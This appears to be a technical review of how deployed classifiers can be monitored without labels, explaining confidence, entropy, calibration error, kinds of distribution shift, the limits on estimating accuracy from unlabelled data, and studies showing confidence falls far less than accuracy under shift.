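# Confidence, Disagreement and Out-of-Distribution Scores as Alarms for Performance Loss in Deployed AI

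## Why deployed models are watched without labels, and the terms needed

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a card payment as "genuine" or "fraudulent". Its developers train it on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the correct class, and measure its accuracy on other labelled examples that they held back from training. Together, these examples are called the source data. The new inputs that the model receives in use are called the deployment data, and they normally arrive without labels. If the deployment data differ from the source data, accuracy can fall, but without labels nobody can detect the fall by counting mistakes.

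Monitoring without labels relies on quantities that anyone running the model can compute immediately, such as the probability attached to each prediction, how much an input differs from the source data, or how often a second model gives a different answer. An alarm built on one of these quantities is useful only to the extent that the quantity changes when the error rate changes.

### Why labels come late or never

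In many uses, the true label becomes available only some time after the prediction. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, give medical diagnosis and credit scoring as examples. A lender who approves a loan cannot check the prediction until the borrower has repaid or defaulted. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period" and says that for card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make. In breast screening, the wait lasts years. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, followed women for up to 39 months to establish which scans a Google system had read correctly, because a missed cancer may surface only at the next screening visit three years later.

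Other labels exist only if someone pays for them, for instance by having a radiologist read the scan again. Some can never be obtained, such as whether an applicant a bank turned down would have repaid. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a model's recommendation can change the treatment and therefore the outcome, so nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The same review discusses a stopgap in which a language model extracts labels from radiologists' written reports, but any extraction errors then affect the monitoring.

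Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, tested how late labels affect an alarm that depends on them. Their model uses survey data from technology workers to predict whether someone seeks mental-health treatment. In a simulation, they gradually weakened the link between the model's most important input and the outcome. The alarm fires when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) drops more than five percentage points below its starting value of 78%. At an assumed 300 cases a day, it first fired after about ten days when labels arrived immediately and after about 17 days when they arrived a week late. With labels a month late, it never fired during the simulation, which ran for five weeks or so, though precision had fallen to 69% by the end. That result depends on the pace of decline they chose, because a slower decline would have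 left time for the month-old labels to arrive. However, they consider a one-year delay the most realistic for this outcome.

A program that crashes leaves an error message, but a classifier whose accuracy has dropped still returns a class and a probability for every input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) wrote in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that classifiers often "fail silently", giving wrong answers with high confidence. A sudden collapse may attract attention, but a gradual decline can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring, as Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration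 had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### An invented scan classifier

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital uses a classifier to read 1,000 scans a week. On source data, its accuracy is 90% and its mean confidence, the average probability it gives to the class it predicts, is 0.93. Then the hospital changes its scanner. Accuracy falls to 75%, which raises the number of misclassified scans from 100 a week to 250, and mean confidence falls to 0.88. Without labels, the hospital can measure the drop in confidence but not the drop in accuracy.

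Scanner changes affect real systems. In the retrospective part of their study, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI would have recalled for further tests 10.9% of women imaged on a newer machine, against 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine from the same manufacturer. This change in the model's output does not by itself establish a change in accuracy.

### From logits to confidence and entropy

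The last layer of a neural classifier produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any positive or negative value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, 0.67, is its confidence.

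If the first logit rises from 2 to 4, confidence jumps to 0.94. The exponential grows so fast that modest changes in the logits produce near-certainty, which Hendrycks and Gimpel say is partly why classifiers make confident mistakes. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its mean confidence was 91%.

Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

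Entropy is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.10. The logits 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.83, and the logits 4, 1 and 0 give 0.27. With two classes, confidence and entropy determine each other, but with more classes, predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both give a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

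### Calibration

The softmax formula does not guarantee that a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence in a prediction matches the probability that the prediction is correct. In the standard example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions each made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It requires labels. One sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, computes the accuracy and the mean confidence within each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

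$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 source scans. The classifier's confidence is above 0.8 on 800 of them, with a mean of 0.97, and it gets 760 (95%) of these right. Its confidence is between 0.6 and 0.8 on the other 200, with a mean of 0.77, and it gets 140 (70%) right. The gaps between mean confidence and accuracy are 0.02 and 0.07, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.03. After the scanner change, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.13, so the ECE is at least 0.13 whatever the bins. But the hospital has no labels for the new scans, so it can't compute the new ECE and has only the old value of 0.03.

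Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were much more overconfident than a small network of an older design. They attributed this partly to training, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. *VOLTA* (2026), however, cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer families of image model, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

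A low ECE can also be misleading. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can hide errors in opposite directions. If half the scans in a bin have confidence 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, the bin shows no gap between average confidence and accuracy. A model can also be well calibrated without telling easy inputs from hard ones. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, including a dummy that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies. The dummy had the best average rank on an ECE-type measure, even though it would be useless as an alarm because its confidence never changes.

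### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of source data and deployment data. Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the correct label. The literature distinguishes kinds of shift by which part of their joint distribution changes, and Guan and colleagues supply a clinical example of each:

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical example |
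|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the mix of inputs, $P(X)$ | the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y \mid X)$ | a hospital uses a model trained on elderly patients for younger ones |
| Label shift | the frequency of the classes, $P(Y)$ | what each class looks like, $P(X \mid Y)$ | a disease becomes far more common during an outbreak |
| Concept shift | the correct label for the same input, $P(Y \mid X)$ | in the pure case, $P(X)$ | new guidelines change the diagnosis for the same findings |

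Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. The new scanner in the invented hospital counts as covariate shift as long as an identical image would still warrant the same diagnosis. Pure concept shift is a problem for any label-free alarm because it leaves the inputs, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged.

These names don't indicate whether the model gets worse. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, imagine a skin-lesion classifier whose patients differ in age between morning and evening. Each batch of images differs from the source data, so a strict test for shift would flag it, but the classifier performs equally well because it was trained on patients of every age. A shift is harmful when it raises the model's error by more than a stated tolerance. The scanner change adds 15 points to the error rate, so it is harmful under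 any tolerance smaller than that. Dolin and colleagues therefore use separate statistical tests for whether the data has changed and whether performance has dropped by more than the tolerance.

### Flagging an input, estimating accuracy, raising an alarm

People use the same scores for different jobs, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another.

Flagging means deciding whether a single input needs attention, such as whether a radiologist should look at a scan before anyone acts on the prediction. A useful score separates errors from correct predictions. This separation is usually summarized by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of errors flagged against the share of correct predictions flagged by mistake as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious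 than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Suppose two wrong predictions have confidences 0.55 and 0.90 and three correct ones have 0.70, 0.95 and 0.99. In five of the six possible pairs, the wrong prediction has the lower confidence, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To measure how well a score detects inputs unlike the source data, those inputs replace the errors in the calculation.

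AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. A threshold that flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct readings would flag 80 of the 100 errors and 90 correct readings in a normal week at the hospital. If only 10 of 1,000 scans were misread, it would flag 8 errors and 99 correct readings.

Estimating accuracy means estimating the share of correct predictions in a whole batch, such as this week's 1,000 predictions. This depends on the level of the score as well as its order. Squaring every confidence would preserve the order, and therefore the AUROC, but lower the mean considerably. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 93%, yet the wrong ones still had a mean confidence of 80%. At the invented hospital, someone who read mean confidence as an accuracy estimate would report 88% after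 the scanner change, which is 13 points too high.

An alarm has to turn a stream of scores into a decision to act, and it helps if the scores track accuracy closely. In *Combine and Conquer* (2024), a study of shift detection, a moving average over 64 images had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's hidden accuracy as the images became more corrupted. However, any two steadily trending curves will correlate strongly almost regardless of detail, and a correlation does not determine when to stop using the model. Waiting for more images also delays the alarm. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that detectors for single satellite images produced results within milliseconds but separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well, while methods that compare whole windows of images could work well once enough images had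 accumulated.

Judging such an alarm requires three quantities. The first is the false alarm rate, the probability that the alarm fires when no harmful shift has occurred. This rate means little without the period it covers. If weeks are independent, a weekly check with a 5% false alarm rate gives a false alarm every 20 weeks on average and has a 93% chance of giving at least one in a year. Amoukou and colleagues set a stricter target, a limit on the probability that the alarm ever fires falsely, however long it runs.

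Power is the probability that the alarm fires when a harmful shift has occurred. It also needs a time limit, because without one an alarm that fires two years after the scanner change would count as a detection. Detection delay is the time, or the number of inputs, between the start of the harmful shift and the alarm. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) states the usual aim, which is to minimize the average delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm above a chosen minimum.

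Shortening the delay before an alarm increases the number of false alarms. At the invented hospital, the scanner change causes 150 extra wrong readings a week, so an alarm that takes three weeks arrives after 450 extra errors. A lower threshold might trigger the alarm in the first week, but staff would also spend more weeks investigating a scanner that is working properly.

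## What can and cannot be detected without labels

Even with unlimited labelled source scans and unlimited unlabelled new ones, the hospital with the new scanner could not work out the classifier's accuracy on the new scans. It would know exactly how often each image occurs with each diagnosis in the source data and how often each image occurs now, but it would not know which diagnoses go with the new scans.

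### When the data determine accuracy

Estimating a classifier's accuracy in deployment without labels there requires assumptions about how the data have shifted. Let $p_s(x,y)$ be the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source data, $p_t(x)$ the distribution of deployment inputs, and $p_t(y \mid x)$ the probability of each label given the input in deployment. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, for an arbitrary classifier, $p_s(x,y)$ and $p_t(x)$ determine deployment accuracy if and only if, under the assumptions made about the shift, they leave only one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$.

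The "if" half is arithmetic. Anyone who knows $p_t(y \mid x)$ can compute the error of a classifier $f$ directly:

$$\mathrm{error}(f) = \sum_x p_t(x)\,\bigl[1 - p_t(f(x) \mid x)\bigr]$$

For the "only if" half, suppose two different sets of label probabilities, P and Q, both fit everything the hospital knows. On some image, P gives "cancer" a probability of 0.9 and Q gives it 0.4. A classifier that answers "no cancer" there is wrong 90% of the time under P and 40% under Q. Now suppose that wherever P and Q differ, a classifier predicts the class that is less likely under P than under Q. Its error is higher under P on every such image, so its overall error rate is also higher under P. The hospital cannot tell which of the two rates is correct, because both fit what it knows.

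The proof needs only one such classifier, so it does not show that every model's accuracy is undetermined. For a particular model, the differences between P and Q might cancel out, but relying on that also requires an assumption about the shift.

No single estimator works for every shift, because an estimator computes its answer only from the source data, the unlabelled deployment data and the model. If these are identical in two situations but accuracy differs, the estimator returns the same number in both and is wrong in at least one.

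### An example with two input values

Suppose that every input is either a or b, and that the model predicts class 1 on b and class 0 on a. In the source data the two classes are equally common. The value b occurs in 90% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, so it makes up 55% of inputs, and the model's accuracy is 85%. In use, b rises to 76% of inputs. The table gives two explanations, counted per 1,000 inputs:

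| | b, class 1 (correct) | b, class 0 (wrong) | a, class 0 (correct) | a, class 1 (wrong) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 450 | 100 | 400 | 50 | 85% |
| Deployment under label shift | 720 | 40 | 160 | 80 | 88% |
| Deployment under covariate shift | 622 | 138 | 213 | 27 | 83.5% |

Under label shift, only the share of class 1, $\pi$, has changed, and b still occurs in 90% of class 1 and 20% of class 0. Solving $0.9\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.76$ gives $\pi = 0.8$. The model is right on 90% of class 1 and 80% of class 0, so accuracy rises as class 1 becomes more common.

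Under covariate shift, the label probabilities for each input value stay the same. In the source data, 81.8% of b inputs belong to class 1 and 88.9% of a inputs belong to class 0. The model is therefore less accurate on b than on a, and its accuracy falls as b becomes more common.

Garg and colleagues write both calculations as reweightings of the source errors. Under label shift, each source example gets the weight $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, which is 1.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 0. In the source data, 5% of inputs are class 1 inputs that the model labels 0, and 10% are class 0 inputs that it labels 1, so the new error is 1.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 12%. Under covariate shift, the weight is $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, which is 1.38 for b and 0.53 for a, and the new error is 16.5%.

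If the tolerance is a drop of one percentage point in accuracy, an alarm should fire under covariate shift but would be false under label shift. Confidence does not help to tell the two apart. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated on source data, with confidence 0.818 on b and 0.889 on a. Its mean confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.835 under both shifts. As an estimate of accuracy, 0.835 is exactly right under covariate shift and 4.5 points too low under label shift.

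The inputs provide some evidence about the kind of shift. Label shift alone can only produce a share of b between 20% and 90%, so a rise to 95% would rule it out, but no share of b would rule out covariate shift. Richer inputs do not necessarily remove the ambiguity. Garg and colleagues give a version with continuous inputs, drawn from two overlapping bell curves, in which the two assumptions again imply different errors. If the labels can change in any way, a 76% share of b is consistent with every accuracy from 0 to 100%. Labels would separate the two explanations, since 95% of b inputs belong to class 1 under label shift and 82% under covariate shift.

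### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

Now suppose b stays at 55% of inputs, but new guidelines move half of the class 1 cases among them to class 0. Accuracy drops from 85% to 62.5%. The model's outputs, OOD scores, disagreement rates and prediction set sizes do not change, because they depend only on the inputs and on models not trained on the new labels. An alarm built on any of these fires as often as it would without the shift, so its power equals its false alarm rate.

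In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) proved a version of this for models that rank shares for trading. Sanderink asked whether an investor could pool the predicted errors for individual shares into a warning that the whole model had stopped working. To check the result on images, Sanderink pooled scores over 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The pooled score detected corrupted pictures (a covariate shift) with an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

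Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans from the company Lending Club. Changing only the labels left the monitored scores, input features, entropy and confidence exactly the same in every time window. The results of both experiments were guaranteed, because the altered labels never enter the calculation. The experiments illustrate the blind spot well, but they don't show how often real concept shifts leave the inputs unchanged.

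Many changes that reduce accuracy probably also alter the inputs. For example, fraudsters who find a new method may also change the amounts and timing of their payments, and an alarm could detect that. Sanderink's theorem requires the joint distribution of the whole batch of inputs to stay the same, so even a change in how inputs vary together might be detectable. But the alarm would be responding to the change in inputs, and the size of that change need not match the loss of accuracy.

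The term "concept drift" can mislead, because *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, including changes in the inputs alone. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, offer a method for detecting concept drift without labels, but by the argument above it can only detect drifts that also change the inputs. Label shift usually changes the mix of inputs too, as it did in the example, so Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) slightly overstate the case in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* when they write that covariate shift is the only kind of shift identifiable without labels. Without an assumption, though, nobody can tell from the inputs whether covariate shift or label shift has happened.

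### Inputs outside the range of the source data

Even under covariate shift, where the label probabilities for each input stay fixed, the figure of 83.5% relied on source labels for both a and b. Garg and colleagues' version of the assumption therefore requires that every deployment input can also occur in the source data.

Suppose instead that 10% of deployment inputs take a new value, c, while a and b keep their old proportions. The model is right on 85% of the familiar inputs, which adds 76.5 percentage points to overall accuracy. It may be anywhere from always wrong to always right on c, so overall accuracy lies between 76.5% and 86.5%. If every input were new, the range would be 0 to 100%. The correct label for c may never have changed, but the source data contain no record of it. An OOD score may well detect that c is new, but it can't establish whether the model gets c wrong.

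Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) give an extreme example in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. A classifier separates circles from squares, and the deployment points lie away from the source points. Another boundary could fit every source label yet give every deployment point the opposite label from the classifier's. If that boundary were the correct one, the classifier's accuracy in deployment would be zero.

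The same gap appears in earlier theorems about training a classifier for new data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) calls the covariate shift assumption "rather weak". Under that assumption, learning can still fail unless the two sets of inputs are also similar and some available classifier has low error on both. The paper also constructs pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but where reweighting source examples to match the new inputs greatly improves learning in one task and badly damages it in the other. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a two-dimensional example in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled new data is enough to determine whether a classifier should use the horizontal or the vertical coordinate.

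Even when the assumptions are sufficient, there may be too little data. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, under very strong assumptions, the number of examples required still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of these examples can be unlabelled.

### Guarantees under stated assumptions

This rules out a guarantee that covers every shift, but an alarm can still be useful, and even carry a guarantee, for shifts of a specified kind. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) make this explicit for prediction sets. A prediction set lists several possible classes so as to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Han, Qu and colleagues require that probability for each class separately.

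Han and colleagues constructed two deployment situations with the same source data and the same inputs, but different labels in one region of the inputs. The two situations need different thresholds for including a class in the list of predicted classes. More unlabelled inputs do not help to tell them apart, so a label-free rule that is safe in both must list more classes than necessary in one of them. Han and colleagues stress that guarantees still hold under covariate shift, label shift or a limited difference between the source and deployment distributions, because each of these assumptions rules out other explanations of the data in advance.

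Rosenfeld and Garg respond to their own extreme case by pointing out that nobody chooses the true labels to defeat the classifier. They assume that the classifier's error rises no more than its disagreement with a simple second model. This second model is trained to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on deployment data. The resulting upper limit on error held for 99% of the shifts they tried on image benchmarks, but for only 75% when the networks had been trained to make source and deployment inputs look alike. They had predicted this failure because such training hides the differences that the method relies on.

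In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, methods whose assumptions are harder to state did less well. Four earlier estimators were off by fairly small amounts on average, but they predicted a model error at least as high as the true one for only 12% to 30% of shifts and underestimated it for the rest. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that anyone who trusts an estimator because it worked on past benchmarks is implicitly assuming that the condition it depends on will hold for future shifts.

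Unlabelled data cannot confirm such an assumption, so support for it has to come from knowledge of what happened. At the hospital, covariate shift is plausible if no guideline changed along with the scanner, though the new images may lie outside the range of the source data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on performance estimation has mostly made strong assumptions about where a change originates, and studies the case where the population changes while data-quality problems occur. For instance, if a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the same recorded number corresponds to a different diagnosis. This breaks the covariate shift assumption even though the relation between actual blood levels and disease is unchanged.

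### The assumption behind each alarm

The conditions under which disagreement alarms work are unusually explicit. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, proved that disagreement corresponds to a real rise in error if each input's correct label stays the same, the inputs shift by no more than a fixed amount, and the increase in disagreement is large enough relative to that amount. Their alarm takes models that are accurate on source data and compares the most they can disagree on deployment inputs with the most they can disagree on source inputs. If the deployment figure is no higher, the alarm's chance of detecting even a harmful shift stays on the order of its false alarm rate.

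Most OOD scores and other tests on inputs compress each input into a few numbers. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that different input distributions can look identical after this compression, so the tests can miss a shift.

Every alarm below misses a pure concept shift, so the last column gives a further loss that each must miss.

| Family of alarm | Assumption | Further loss it must miss |
|---|---|---|
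| Confidence and entropy | Predictions become less decided when errors increase | New errors made with the usual confidence |
| OOD scores | Errors increase on inputs that differ from source data in the features the score measures | Errors on inputs with ordinary scores |
| Disagreement within a deep ensemble | The networks make different mistakes | Mistakes that all the networks share |
| A second model trained to disagree | The correct labels stay the same, and the second model can find the region where the deployed model fails | Errors where the second model still agrees with the deployed one |
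| Accuracy estimates from reweighted source data | The shift is of the stated kind: covariate shift within the source range, or label shift | Losses from another kind of shift that leave the reweighted estimate unchanged |
| Accuracy estimates from confidence, such as average thresholded confidence, which counts the inputs above a cut-off | The relation between confidence and accuracy carries over from source data | Losses that change this relation but not the confidences |
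| Conformal prediction sets | For the coverage guarantee, source and deployment examples are exchangeable (their order carries no information) or differ in a known way; for an alarm, sets grow when errors increase | Correct classes missing from sets of the usual size |

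## Checking whether confidence falls when accuracy falls

To check how closely mean confidence follows accuracy, researchers can divide the points of confidence lost by the points of accuracy lost. At the invented hospital, confidence fell by 5 points and accuracy by 15, a ratio of one third. If the ratio were 1, staff could read the accuracy loss directly from the drop in confidence, and if it were 0, confidence would give no warning. Researchers can compute this ratio in experiments because they also have labels for the shifted data.

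### Corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring or adding noise, each at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew.

They compared a plain network with two remedies. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which developers choose on labelled source data so that confidence matches accuracy there. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here ten, trained from different random starts. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 distorted versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

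| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion and much less well under strong distortion. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Their size alone does not explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion. Ensembles lost their advantage when predicting ad clicks, a task where Ovadia and colleagues replaced some input categories at random. The median ECE there was 0.100 for the ensemble, 0.097 for the plain network and 0.113 for temperature scaling.

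Overconfidence also varies with the type of corruption. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, across 19 corruptions, confidence was most inflated under noise, where it exceeded accuracy by 38 points on average.

### Inputs far from the source data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers alone. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes such a network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The proof goes as follows:

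1. Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing its input through. As long as no unit switches, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on-off patterns therefore divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides.
2. Multiply an input by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never return to it. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them for good.
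3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k + a_k$, where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the highest logit and all the others grows without limit.
4. The softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so confidence approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes with slopes 0.5 and 0.3 and no constant terms. Confidence is 0.55 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$, whether or not the prediction is correct. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps between the class scores, so confidence reaches 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$ instead of 50.

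The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues raised a CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 99.9% by multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1, but most of the results were not valid images. The theorem is probably more relevant to tables of measurements, where a change of units can make a recorded value a thousand times larger.

On real images from other collections, confidence fell, but much less than accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. None of the house numbers belongs to its classes, so its accuracy fell from 91% to zero. The ratio of confidence lost to accuracy lost was about 0.16. Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give low confidence on noise images, which cut its confidence on house numbers to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs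 look much more like the source data, the second network's confidence was still 0.76.

### New subtypes of known classes

An input can be new to a model and still look ordinary. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) trained classifiers to predict broad classes from images of only some subtypes of each class, then tested them on the remaining subtypes. For example, a model that learned the class "dog" from some breeds must classify a breed missing from its training data, where the correct answer is still one of the model's classes, "dog".

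They used ImageNet-25 (25 broad categories), two tasks from the BREEDS benchmark (Living-17 and Nonliving-26), 25 orders of species from the iNaturalist collection, and CIFAR-100. They trained five architectures from scratch: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt. On the small CIFAR-100 images, they used only AlexNet and ResNet-18.

Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on the other datasets.

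| Benchmark | Subtypes seen / unseen | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Mean confidence, seen → unseen | Confidence lost per point of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 383 / 3,872 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 0.37 |
| Living-17 | 34 / 34 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 0.27 |
| Nonliving-26 | 52 / 52 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 0.42 |
| iNaturalist | 3,427 / 3,427 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 0.29 |
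| CIFAR-100 | 60 / 40 | 84.7% → 44.8% | 90.9% → 78.5% | 0.31 |

To test whether any loss of accuracy would have moved confidence this little, Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to images of the seen subtypes. For each kind, they found the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on the unseen subtypes. On average across every benchmark except CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by about 28 points in both cases, but confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and 9.9 on unseen subtypes. That is roughly 0.6 and 0.35 points of confidence per point of accuracy. The difference appeared on all four benchmarks. The evidence is most limited on iNaturalist, where they could match only three corruptions because most of the others lowered accuracy too much even at the lowest severity.

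OOD scores did little to identify the new subtypes. Confidence and the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, separated unseen from seen subtypes with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74 on ImageNet-25 and the BREEDS tasks and 0.56 on iNaturalist. Distance to the nearest source class in the network's internal features did slightly worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.47. According to Su and colleagues, this happens because a network trained only on broad labels learns to represent all subtypes of a class similarly, so a new subtype resembles the old ones.

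The damage varied widely across classes. ResNet-50 was still 96% accurate on unseen kinds of dog when the training data included 117 kinds, but its accuracy on big cats fell from 96% to 5% when the data included only three, and its ECE on the unseen kinds was 0.81. In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of training images per class fixed. The increase in ECE on unseen subtypes shrank from 0.31 to 0.23, so more varied training data helps even without more images.

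Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet also helped, raising the ratio on ImageNet-25 from 0.37 to 0.52. The feature distance then separated unseen from seen subtypes with an AUROC of 0.75. With pretraining, the ratio for corruption was 0.56, close to the ratio for unseen subtypes, partly because confidence responded less to corruption than it did without pretraining.

### Failed level and failed ranking

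Mean confidence can stay where it is while accuracy falls, which is a failure of level. Separately, wrong predictions can stop having lower confidence than correct ones, which is a failure of ranking. Suppose the hospital's classifier gives confidence 0.95 to 500 scans and 0.85 to another 500:

| | Accuracy at confidence 0.95 | Accuracy at confidence 0.85 | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC for errors |
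|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 95% | 85% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Level fails | 85% | 65% | 75% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Level and ranking fail | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.90 | 0.50 |

When only the level of confidence fails, recalibration can repair it completely by replacing 0.95 with 0.85 and 0.85 with 0.65. If the ranking also fails, replacing both values with 0.75 corrects the mean, but a radiologist with time to recheck 100 scans would not know which to choose. Recalibration that keeps the scans in the same order cannot change the AUROC.

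Even correcting the confidence level is of limited use for an alarm. The hospital could find the right replacement values only with labels for the new scans, and with those labels it could measure the accuracy directly. Using the source labels instead would leave the values unchanged, because the model is already calibrated on them.

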